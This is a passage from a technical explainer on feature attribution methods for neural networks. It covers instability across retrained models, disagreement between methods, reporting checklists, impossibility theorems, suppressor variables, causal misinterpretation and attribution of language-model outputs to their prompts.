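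Kiourti and colleagues tested their new measure on digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, with one well-trained and one poorly trained network for each dataset. An older sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last among the attribution methods on the well-trained CIFAR-10 network but fourth on the poorly trained one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order on both networks, which they take as a sign that it tests the method rather than the network.

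The scale of the scores could also make the methods rank in the same order each time. Under their definition of the measure, dividing all of a method's scores by ten would make it look ten times as robust without changing its heatmaps. They also set a loose limit on the difference in class score, allowing a difference of up to 5, which multiplies the odds of the class by about 150 if the other classes' scores stay the same.

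SmoothGrad came second for robustness but last on a measure of fidelity, and Kiourti and colleagues ask whether robustness and fidelity conflict. The fidelity measure adds up the scores of the removed pixels and correlates the sum with the fall in output. This puts SmoothGrad at a disadvantage, because its scores are slopes rather than contributions to the output. Sarpong and Commey cite a result by Yeh and colleagues that smoothing an attribution lowers its maximum sensitivity and, under certain conditions, does not worsen its infidelity.

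A practical way to test whether attributions are stable across inputs is to use changes that occur in practice, such as a second scan of the same patient or the known error of a blood test. The user excludes any changed inputs for which the model's output also changed noticeably, then compares the variables ranked highest by the attribution method for the rest. Methods that sample, such as LIME, can give different attributions for the same input, so the user first has to measure the variation between random seeds and subtract it from the variation apparently caused by changing the input.

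### Fifty networks, fifty rankings

Networks with the same design and training data can give different attributions because training starts from random weights. *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models* (de Oña and Garrido, 2014) measured this effect using surveys of 858 bus passengers in Granada, who scored 12 aspects of the service, such as frequency and cleanliness, from 0 to 10. De Oña and Garrido trained 50 networks for each hidden-layer size from 1 to 30 units. Six hidden units gave the lowest average error, so they analysed the 50 networks of that size, which differed only in their starting weights.

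They scored the variables with connection weights, partial derivatives, the profile method and a method that adds noise to one variable at a time. With partial derivatives, any variable could have any importance from 0 to 100%, depending on the network. Scores from connection weights also varied very widely. The other two methods gave narrower ranges for some variables. With the profile method, for example, frequency always scored above 70% and cleanliness below 50%.

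When de Oña and Garrido averaged each variable's importance over the 50 networks, the four methods gave similar rankings. Under the profile method, frequency ranked first (100%), speed second (78%) and cleanliness last (3%). So much of the apparent disagreement between methods on a single network can come from that network. The averages describe what networks of this design usually learn from these surveys, but the network in use may rely on a variable that has little influence in most of the others, so it still needs its own attribution.

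### Why no ranking fits every retrained model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this conflict has no complete solution when variables are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. They consider three properties of an importance ranking:

- Faithful: if variable j has a higher score than variable k in a model, the ranking for that model puts j above k.
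- Stable: the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- Complete: the ranking puts one variable above the other in every pair, without ties. (This is unrelated to completeness in the sense of scores adding up to the output.)

Suppose two models trained on the same data score features j and k in opposite orders. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say j. If the ranking is stable, j is also first for the model that scores k higher, which makes the ranking unfaithful to that model. The same argument applies if the ranking puts k first, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once.

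The proof is short because it relies mostly on the premise that models with opposite orders exist. The identical inputs from the discussion of permutation importance give a simple example, since a model that outputs x1 and one that outputs x2 both predict perfectly but rank the variables in opposite orders. More generally, if j and k are interchangeable in the data, swapping them inside a model gives another model that predicts equally well.

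Rankings flip when two variables are both correlated and similar in importance. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs in data from LendingClub, even though one pair of variables had a correlation of 0.86. In each correlated pair, one variable was clearly more important than the other.

### How often rankings flip

The flip rate measures how often two variables swap places in the ranking when someone retrains the model. Suppose 12 of 20 networks rank x1 above x2, and 8 rank it below. The flip rate is 8/20 = 40% if we count the networks in the minority, or 96/190 ≈ 51% if we count the pairs of networks that disagree. Caraker and colleagues use both definitions, so a reported flip rate should come with its definition.

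Researchers trained 20 neural networks on measurements of 569 breast tumours and used KernelSHAP to score the importance of the 30 variables. Of the 435 pairs of variables, 87% had a flip rate above 10%. Worst perimeter and worst area, two measurements of cell nuclei with a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in the importance ranking in 40% of the networks.

KernelSHAP also relies on random samples, which could have caused some of the flips. To test this, Caraker and colleagues explained a single network 20 times with different background samples. Only 11% of the feature pairs had a flip rate above 10%, and the order of worst perimeter and worst area never changed. With 200 background cases instead of 50, the share of pairs above 10% fell to 4%. Most of the instability therefore came from differences between the networks.

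The 87% figure for neural networks covers all pairs of variables, including pairs that hardly matter and whose order is of little interest. It could also be inflated, because Caraker and colleagues generally split the data into training and test sets differently for each model, so the scores came from different cases. When they tested the effect of this on gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, 37% of pairs were unstable with changing splits but 23% when all the models shared the same training and test data.

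### A test for unstable pairs

To find unstable pairs, Caraker and colleagues retrain the model M times and record the difference between the two variables' importance scores each time. They then compute

Z = |average difference| / (standard deviation of the differences / √M)

The test marks a pair as unstable if Z is below 1.96. Suppose that five networks give differences of 0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and −0.2. The average is 0.12 and the standard deviation is 0.26, so Z is 0.12 / (0.26 / √5), or about 1.0, and the pair is marked as unstable.

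Two variables can pass the test and still switch order more often than Caraker and colleagues suggest. Their formula for normally distributed differences gives a flip rate of Φ(−Z/√M), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At Z = 1.96, this is 19% for five models and 35% for 25 models. Yet they state that the flip rate is at most about 2.5% when Z is 1.96 or more, apart from a correction that shrinks as M grows. When Z is large, the order of the two averages is probably right, but the next network may still rank the variables the other way, so users should report the estimated flip rate as well as Z.

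A threshold of 1.96 also assumes that the standard deviation is known accurately, but five models are very few to estimate it from. The usual t-test threshold for five values is 2.78.

### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose a method called DASH, which is much like de Oña and Garrido's remedy. They train many models, average each variable's importance and rank the averages. With M models, the variance of an average falls in proportion to 1/M, so the ranking becomes more stable with more models. Perfectly interchangeable variables should approach a tie, which sacrifices completeness in their sense. In practice, two averages are almost never exactly equal, so the user has to decide when a difference is small enough to report as a tie.

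In their experiments with gradient-boosted trees, averaging over 25 models brought the flip rate below 1% on simulated data. It did much less for worst perimeter and worst area, their hardest pair on the tumour data:

| Models in each average | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 45% | 44% | 45% | 30% | 0% |

The zero in the last column isn't evidence that 50 models are enough. Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50, so every average of 50 used the same models and had to give the same ranking. Their own formula for the number of models needed to bring the flip rate down to 5% is

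M = 2.71 · (standard deviation of the differences / average difference)²

For this pair the average difference is about 0.15 standard deviations, which gives about 120 models.

Averaging also changes what the attribution explains. In a simulated lending experiment, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models on data with eight variables, five of which were correlated kinds of income. Of 6,602 applicants refused a loan, 43% received a different top reason depending on which model was used. The average gives each applicant one consistent reason, but that may not be the main reason in the model used to refuse the loan. The average is better for a researcher looking for important variables, but a lender explaining a particular refusal needs the scores from the model used for that decision, along with a warning if retraining would change them.

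### When methods disagree

Two attribution methods can give different answers for the same input and network. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four considered the sizes of the scores incomparable between methods. They cared more about which variables ranked highest, in what order and with which signs.

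Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The following rankings are invented:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age, positive | Age, positive |
| 2 | Debt, positive | Income, positive |
| 3 | Income, negative | Debt, positive |

Four of the measures compare the top k variables, here with k = 3:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top k that both lists contain, which is 3/3.
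- Rank agreement counts only shared variables in the same position. Only age qualifies, so it is 1/3.
- Sign agreement counts shared variables with the same sign, which are age and debt, so it is 2/3.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign, which gives 1/3.

The other two measures, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare the order of a set of variables chosen by the user. For these three variables, only debt and income change places, so the rank correlation is 0.5 and the pairwise rank agreement is 2/3.

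Feature agreement depends heavily on k. In a model with ten variables, two random rankings share half of their top five on average, and they always share all of their top ten. An agreement of 0.5 may therefore be no better than chance.

Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to six attribution methods, four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

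### Different questions and real errors

Sarpong and Commey suggest a better procedure for comparing two methods. The first step is to check that both explain the same output and use the same features, since scores for words aren't comparable with scores for word fragments. The second is to compare their baselines and value functions. The third is to run each method with more samples or steps to see how far its scores are from their final values. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a real disagreement between the methods.

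In the example network at (2, 1), gradient times input and integrated gradients from (0, 0) rank the variables in opposite orders, but neither is wrong, because they measure different things. By contrast, when integrated gradients gives different scores with five steps than with 100, the difference is an error that more steps will remove. The small difference between integrated gradients and the exact Shapley values from the same baseline arises because the two methods divide the interaction between x1 and x2 differently, so more computation will not remove it.

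Agreement between methods can also be misleading. Gradient times input, NNexplainer and the version of LRP that includes biases amount to the same formula for this network, so a vote among methods would count one answer three times.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between attribution methods part of the training objective, so the person training the network can decide how much disagreement to accept. This may be useful when users need consistent explanations, but it changes the network and doesn't show which explanation of the original network was better. Agreement also doesn't show that the explanations are correct, because methods can agree perfectly while missing the same thing.

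### What to report

Most of these disagreements are easier to resolve if whoever computed the attribution has recorded how they did it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist, which the table applies to integrated gradients on the example network.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model, input and the output to explain | f at (2, 1), raw output 3.5 |
| What counts as a feature, and any changes made for display | x1 and x2 separately, signed scores |
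| Baseline or reference data | (0, 0) |
| Value function or perturbation distribution | A missing variable is set to 0 |
| Path or sampling design | Straight line, 100 steps |
| Axioms that the method does and doesn't satisfy | Completeness and implementation invariance hold, but consistency does not |
| Approximation error, seeds and uncertainty | The scores add up to 3.495 instead of 3.5. No random sampling |
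| Result of a randomisation check | With output weights 0.5 and −2, the scores change from (2.29, 1.21) to (−1.43, 0.93) |
| One measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Infidelity is 0.06 when either variable is set to 0. Maximum sensitivity is about 0.12 for r = 0.1 |
| Known weaknesses in this setting | From (1, 0), x1 would score 0 |

The checklist includes random seeds and a measure of stability, but the seeds are those of the attribution method and the suggested stability measures apply to a fixed network. Neither shows how the scores would change after retraining. A study that draws conclusions about which variables matter should therefore also report the number of retrained models, what differed between them and the flip rates of the pairs it discusses.

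For correlated variables, Caraker and colleagues recommend a short disclosure that names the group, gives its flip rate and describes its members as interchangeable. That last word can mislead, because one particular network may use only one of them. A disclosure for the tumour networks could say:

> Worst perimeter and worst area have a correlation of 0.98. We trained 20 networks, and 8 of them ranked these two variables in the opposite order from the other 12. We therefore draw no conclusion about which matters more for prediction in general. The scores shown here describe the network in use, and retraining it may change the order of these two variables.

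## What an attribution does not show about the model, the data or causes

A high attribution score, even a stable and well-documented one, does not by itself show that changing the variable would change the model's output, that the variable is related to the target, or that changing the variable in the world would change the outcome. People often misread high scores in these ways.

### Whether the output would change

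Suppose a model has one input, x, and we explain its output at x = 2 with a baseline of 0. Completeness requires the score for x to equal the output at 2 minus the output at 0. The table gives this score for four functions, along with the effect of raising x slightly.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score of x | Change in output from x = 2 to x = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | 2 | +0.1 |
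| 2·x − ReLU(2·x − 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2·x − 4·ReLU(x − 1.5) | 0 | 2 | 2 | −0.2 |
| x + 5·ReLU(1 − x) | 5 | 2 | −3 | +0.1 |

The top three functions have the same score, but the output rises in one, stays the same in another and falls in the third. The top and bottom functions behave identically near x = 2, yet their scores are 2 and −3. By changing a function far from the input, we can combine any behaviour near the input with any score.

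Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim turn this into a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They treat reading an attribution as a statistical test, in which the user sees a score and decides whether the model has some behaviour, such as an output that rises with x1. The test's sensitivity is the probability of a "yes" when the model has the behaviour, and its specificity is the probability of a "no" when it doesn't. For any complete and linear method,

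worst-case sensitivity + worst-case specificity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the score and answers "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%, which also add up to 1. So in the worst case, the score is no better than guessing.

The theorem assumes a class of models rich enough that functions can behave in any of the relevant ways near the input and still vary freely elsewhere. Piecewise-linear functions, which ReLU networks can compute, are rich enough. At least some of the baselines must also lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Linearity extends the argument to many variables. If a model adds up separate functions of each variable, the score of x1 depends only on the function of x1, so any function in the table could be one term of a much larger model.

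The theorem is about what users can't infer from complete and linear methods, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Later papers have misreported it. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Caraker and colleagues, whose own theorem concerns rankings of collinear variables, write that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

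Some inferences also remain valid despite the theorem. In the one-variable example, a score of 2 correctly gives the fall in output if x returned to 0. The score is no longer exact when variables interact. In the example network, integrated gradients gives x1 a score of 2.29, but setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by 2.5. The theorem proves that misleading functions exist but, like the counterexamples to SHAP, doesn't show how often training produces them.

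### Asking the model directly

Besides the proof, the paper reports experiments on eight datasets, with tasks that include identifying spurious features and finding changes that would reverse an unwanted decision. It concludes that once the user has defined the task, evaluating the model many times can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

One can test whether raising x1 tends to raise the output, for example, by drawing many increases from a chosen range, running the model on each and counting how often the output rises. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 740 evaluations are enough to estimate the share of increases that raise the output to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Getting within one point takes about 18,400, close to the roughly 20,000 in the paper's discussion of this approach. These numbers don't depend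 on how many inputs the model has.

In the example network at (2, 1), this test would show that raising x1 has no effect, even though x1 has a score of 2.29. The user still has to choose the range of changes and what happens to the other variables, but these choices are part of the question instead of settings inside a method.

### When the model is simple enough

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for methods that needn't be complete or linear. It starts with every function in a class that makes the observed prediction, then keeps only those that would also receive the observed explanation. It counts the explanation as informative if the remaining functions allow fewer combinations of predictions on a random sample of inputs than the full starting set. An explanation that meets this definition may still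 tell the user very little.

Gradients are not informative for the class of all differentiable functions, and SHAP is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Explaining any finite number of inputs doesn't change this. Both methods become informative when the class is simple enough, with limited slopes and curvature for gradients and limited tree depth for SHAP.

Such limits help us predict the output when the input changes. Suppose a function of one variable has an output of 3.5 and a slope of 1.5 at the input, and its slope changes by at most 1 per unit of x. Raising x by 0.2 then gives an output between 3.78 and 3.82. Without the limit, the output could be anything. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest supplementing explanations with information about the model's robustness. Their proofs are for tabular data, and someone explaining a large network may not know of any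 useful limit.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated variables. One score per variable can be too few, as in the saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). At (1, 1), removing either variable alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. If we add up the scores to predict the effects of removing x1, x2 or both, at least one prediction must be wrong by 1/3 or more. The paper proposes scoring groups of variables, which here means one score for the pair.

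### Slopes and contributions don't fit in one list

Some users want scores to show how sensitive the output is to each input at the current point, while others want scores that add up to the output. The example network follows the same formula, 2 + 1.5·x2, at (2, 1) and (4, 2), so its sensitivities are the same at both points. But integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives (2.29, 1.21) at the first point and (2.29, 2.71) at the second, so the top-ranked variable changes from x1 to x2.

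*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves that this conflict is unavoidable. Srinivas and Fleuret call a saliency map weakly dependent on the input if it stays the same throughout each region where the network is linear. Their broad version of completeness requires only that the output can be recovered from the map and the input. No method can meet both requirements for piecewise-linear functions in general, because a linear function of D variables has D weights and a bias, or D + 1 numbers, while a saliency map has only D.

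Their solution is to give the biases scores too. For a ReLU network,

output = Σ (slope for input i · input i) + Σ (slope for bias k · bias k)

In the example network at (2, 1), the second unit's bias gets a score of (−1)·(−2) = 2, the amount missing from gradient times input. The scores now add up to 3.5, but neither variable gets any of that 2. In a convolutional network, the bias scores have positions in the image, so Srinivas and Fleuret can combine them into a heatmap. The heatmap is only approximate because they take absolute values and rescale the scores before adding them.

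### A high score for a variable unrelated to the target

An attribution can describe the model correctly and still mislead a reader about the data. Suppose the target z is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One sensor measures z with noise, x1 = z + d, and another measures only the noise, x2 = d. The noise is independent of z, so x2 alone does not help predict z. But the model x1 − x2 cancels the noise and recovers z exactly, which makes x2 a suppressor variable.

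When z = 1 and d = 3, the inputs are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. To calculate the scores below, we assume that d is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 9.

| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 4 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients from zeros | 4 | −3 |
| Marginal Shapley values | 4 | −3 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Permutation importance, squared error | 20 | 18 |
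| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

Only the last row gives x2 a score of zero. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) proposed this score for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In their version of the example, the noise might be a heartbeat. They call a classifier a backward model because it reconstructs the signal from the recordings, whereas a forward model describes how the signal produces the recordings. For a linear model with a single output, multiplying the covariance matrix of the inputs by the weights gives the forward pattern, up to scale. Each entry of the product is the covariance between one input and the model's output. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies this conversion to classifier weights before interpreting them.

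A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In another of their examples, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second only 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class. A surgeon who used the weights to locate a brain function could operate in the wrong place.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for many methods on a similar problem with correlated noise. Gradients, permutation importance, LIME, integrated gradients and both versions of SHAP all assign importance to the suppressor. The paper's printed formula for integrated gradients contains squared inputs, but the correct score for a linear model, the weight times the distance from the baseline, leads to the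 same conclusion. Deletion tests don't solve the problem, because removing the suppressor makes the model less accurate and so the suppressor counts as important. Methods that use the correlations in the data can give it a score of zero, although conditional SHAP uses them and does not.

### Whether crediting a suppressor is an error

Wilming and colleagues define a variable as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Haufe and colleagues, who later called for formal definitions of a correct explanation, call this the statistical association property and consider it necessary for common uses of attribution. In their medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a model may use age to judge whether a reading is unusually high. A doctor who sees a high score for age could wrongly conclude that older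 people are more at risk.

One reply is that these attributions are correct but answer a different question from the one the user asked. The model x1 − x2 uses x2. If the second sensor failed and read 0, the output would jump from 1 to 4, so an engineer responsible for the sensors should want x2 to score highly. A method that gave x2 a score of zero would hide this dependence. Such a method could also credit a variable that the model ignores, because that variable may correlate with the output.

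The reply is convincing for questions about the function, but it doesn't justify conclusions about the data. In the sensor example, the output equals z and is statistically independent of x2, even though the formula contains x2. Haufe and colleagues apply the same reasoning to hiring. A high score for a protected attribute could mean that the model uses the attribute to favour one group, or to remove the attribute's influence from another variable.

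It is too strict, as a general rule, to call a variable important only if it is associated with the target on its own. If the target is whether two fair coins differ, neither coin would count as important, although together they determine it. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is limited to a linear problem and that complex settings need clearer definitions. One can report a variable's attribution next to its direct association with the target. A user who sees a high attribution but no association can then check for suppression or an interaction.

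### Watermarks with and without information

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether heatmaps distinguish informative marks from uninformative ones. They used 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one version of the data, on half of each in a second, and on none in a third. Networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 on similar test data but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

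Clark and colleagues then computed attributions for each network on test images with and without the watermark, using deconvolution, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and two versions of LRP. They measured the average attribution in the watermark's area relative to the average over the whole image. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been informative in training accounted for at most 3%. The methods gave the watermark a lot of attribution even for networks trained only on images without one.

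This is strong evidence against taking a highlighted watermark as proof that a network learned a shortcut. It doesn't show that the heatmaps were wrong about the networks. The mark did affect the outputs of networks trained without watermarks, which scored 0.90 on clean images but 0.87 when half the images had one. Clark and colleagues also used absolute scores, which can't show whether the mark counted for or against a class. But the methods gave watermarks substantially less attribution when smaller numbers encoded brighter pixels, which suggests that part of the score reflects how the image is coded.

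### Whether the outcome would change in the world

Changing a model's input differs from changing the quantity that the input measures. If we edit the recorded value of x2 in the sensor example from 3 to 4, the output falls from 1 to 0. If the noise itself rises from 3 to 4, both sensor readings change and the output stays at 1. The target z stays the same in both cases. Haufe and colleagues warn that advice on how to change a model's output may involve changing suppressors or symptoms, which can't affect the real outcome.

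Even a variable that affects the outcome can receive a misleading score. In an invented example, a drug lowers blood pressure by 20 units. Each unit of blood pressure adds 0.1 percentage points to a patient's stroke risk, so the drug lowers the risk by 2 points. Severe illness adds 5 points to the risk but does not affect blood pressure. Doctors prefer to treat the sickest patients, so 80% of treated patients are severely ill, compared with 20% of untreated ones.

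The table shows the drug's score in four models for a treated patient, relative to the same patient recorded as untreated. Each model makes the best possible predictions from its inputs.

| Inputs to the model | Score of the drug, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Drug | +1 |
| Drug and severity | −2 |
| Drug and blood pressure | +3 |
| Drug, severity and blood pressure | 0 |

All four scores are correct for their models, but only −2 is the drug's total effect. Without severity as an input, the model attributes some of the risk from severe illness to the drug. When blood pressure is an input, the drug's score excludes the benefit of lowering it, because the model already receives the lowered value.

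To interpret a score as a causal effect, we need to assume that the variable influences the outcome and not the reverse. The other inputs must account for every common cause of the two, as severity does here. For the total effect, they must also leave out the variable's consequences, such as blood pressure. The model has to estimate the outcome accurately for both values being compared, which requires enough comparable treated and untreated patients. The baseline also has to represent the alternative we care about, such as no treatment.

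Accurate predictions can't confirm these assumptions, since the model that uses all three variables predicts best yet gives the drug a score of zero. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and colleagues showing that reliable advice on changing an outcome generally requires complete knowledge of the causal relations, which observational data alone can't provide. A randomised trial avoids much of this difficulty because chance decides who gets the drug, so severe illness will be about equally common in both groups. The difference in their stroke rates then estimates the drug's effect without an attribution.

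## Attributing a language model's output to its prompt

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats this until the answer is complete. To attribute the answer to the prompt, the user therefore has to decide which number to explain, what counts as a missing token, and how to combine scores from many steps.

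### From one token to a whole answer

If the answer is a single word, such as "Positive" or "Negative" for a film review, the user can explain that word's raw score or log probability. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log probability is the sum of their log probabilities. The effect of a sentence in the prompt on the answer's log probability is therefore the sum of its effects on the tokens' log probabilities.

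In an invented example, a model answers "Eiffel Tower". The probability of "Eiffel" is 0.8 with a certain sentence in the prompt and 0.02 without it. The probability of "Tower" is 0.99 either way, because the model has already written "Eiffel". The sentence's effect is log(0.8/0.02) ≈ 3.7 on the first token and 0 on the second, which gives a sum of 3.7 and an average of 1.8. Averaging makes answers of different lengths comparable, but predictable tokens such as "Tower" bring the average closer to zero.

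A missing token can mean a deleted token, a vector of zeros, a mask symbol or a plausible substitute. Substitutes keep the text natural but take more computation. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) timed several methods on film reviews with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1:

| Method | Seconds per review |
|---|---|
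| Attention weights | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 |
| ReAGent, which substitutes words | 17.50 |
| Value Zeroing, which zeroes token representations | 45.20 |

These times are for a one-word answer. Explaining each token of a 200-token answer separately with integrated gradients would take over 20 minutes.

### Attention weights and gradients

Attention weights take little extra computation to obtain because the model already computes them. At each position, an attention layer adds up the value vectors v_i of the available tokens, each multiplied by a weight λ_i. The weight determines how much a value vector is scaled, but not how that vector affects the model's output.

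Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, adds this information. It computes the slope w_c of the next token's score with respect to each channel c of the layer's output, and scores token i as

H_i = ReLU( Σ_c w_c · λ_i · v_ic )

Grad-ELLM then adds up the scores over a chosen number of layers. It also replaces the usual attention weights, which tend to concentrate on a few tokens, with the underlying similarities rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The next table applies the formula to invented numbers for the prediction "Negative". The value effect is Σ_c w_c·v_ic.

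| Token | Attention weight | Value effect | Weight times effect | Rescaled weight | Grad-ELLM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.88 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.10 |
| boring | 0.10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 3.40 |
| film | 0.02 | 5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

Attention ranks "the" first, although "boring" contributes about nine times as much. The rescaling gives "film" a score of zero, although "film" contributes slightly more than "the".

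Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often correlate weakly with other importance measures, and that very different weights can produce similar predictions. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) recounts this finding and the reply that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation. Attention can still rank words usefully. In Huang and Chan's deletion test on the Mistral model, deleting words in order of attention changed the predicted label more often, on average, than deleting them in the order given by any other method.

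As with the attention weights in the beer-review test, a token's score in a later layer may be partly due to a neighbouring token. AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, avoids this by propagating relevance all the way back to the input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements it as gradient times input, using a single backward pass with altered rules at the attention and normalisation layers.

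### Removing sentences from the context

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) explains an answer, or one statement in it, by removing sentences from the material the model was given. Like LIME, it removes them at random, but it gives every altered copy equal weight and takes the scores directly from a lasso regression. The regression predicts log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model would produce the original answer. This quantity suits a linear model better than p because it has no upper or lower limit.

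Usually only a few sentences matter for a statement, so the lasso needs few copies. In one example, 32 copies were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas removing each sentence in turn would take 98 copies.

Random removal also helps with repeated information. Suppose two sentences state the same date, and p is 0.9 if either is present and 0.1 if both are missing. Removing one sentence at a time gives both a score of zero. A linear fit to all four combinations gives each a score of about 2.2, before the lasso shrinks the scores.

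ContextCite's scores identify the sentences in the prompt that led to a statement, which may not be the ones that support it. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, ContextCite should highlight the misread sentence, while a search for supporting evidence might find nothing. If the statement comes from the model's training, no sentence should score highly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues partly evaluate the method by how well its scores predict the effect of removing random sentences, a test that suits ContextCite because it fits its scores to such removals.

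### Averaging over the missing token

Shilpika and colleagues neither delete a token nor replace it with a fixed value. Their score for a prompt token is

A = log( probability of the answer given the prompt / probability of the answer if that token is unknown )

To compute the denominator, they put every token t in the vocabulary in the missing position and average the resulting probabilities of the answer. By Bayes' rule, the weight of t is proportional to

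P(t given the earlier tokens) · P(the later prompt tokens given the earlier ones and t)

The model supplies both factors, so the method needs only its output probabilities.

Suppose a model completes the prompt "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the rest of the prompt leaves three candidates for the country: France with 20% probability, Italy with 30% and Spain with 50%. The probability of "Paris" is 0.9 with France and 0.01 with either of the others. The weighted average is 0.188, so "France" scores log(0.9/0.188) ≈ 1.57. If an earlier sentence raises the probability of France to 99%, the score drops to 0.01.

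As with conditional shuffling, a token can therefore score near zero even when the model uses it. Averaging over likely substitutes is a choice of value function, though Shilpika and colleagues call the method parameter-free.

Shilpika and colleagues tested eight models, none larger than 1.7 billion parameters, on seven prompts. On four measures of faithfulness, the method usually matched or beat five others, though seven prompts are too few to rank methods. It also takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a 30-token prompt requires about 1.5 million substitutions. To reduce this number, they suggest using only the most likely substitutes.

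In one case, a small Llama model gave a muddled answer to a question about a passage, and part of the word "Passage" had a negative score. Changing the word to "Sentence" made the answer coherent. The score didn't predict this improvement, because a negative score means that other tokens in its place would make the original, muddled answer more likely.

### A metric that depends on the average score

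To test token scores, Zhao and Shan proposed two soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The sufficiency test keeps each token's vector with a probability equal to its score s_i, between 0 and 1, and otherwise replaces the vector with zeros. The comprehensiveness test removes tokens with those probabilities instead. Both compare the resulting change in the next-token probabilities, Δ, with the change Δ₀ when every vector is zero:

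soft sufficiency = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ) / Δ₀

soft comprehensiveness = Δ / Δ₀

Huang and Chan point out that the sufficiency test keeps more words for a method with higher average scores, so that method can get a better result without ranking the words better. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a sufficiency of 0.132. DeepLIFT kept 20 and got 0.087, and Value Zeroing kept 8 and got 0.032. Random scores did better on this uncorrected metric than every method except Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 words and got 0.138.

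Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share π of the m words:

(1/m) · Σ_i s_i^α = π

Suppose method A gives four words the scores 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04, and method B gives them 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Both methods rank the words identically, but if each score is the probability of keeping a word, A keeps 0.88 words on average and B keeps 1.6. To keep a fraction π = 0.4 of the words on average, A's scores must be raised to the power α = 0.5 and B's to the power α = 1. A's scores then equal B's, so both methods get the same result.

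Huang and Chan repeated the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and measured the area under the curve. The table gives averages over five datasets, and higher values are better.

| Method | Llama, sufficiency | Llama, comprehensiveness | Mistral, sufficiency | Mistral, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |
| Attention weights | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
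| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |

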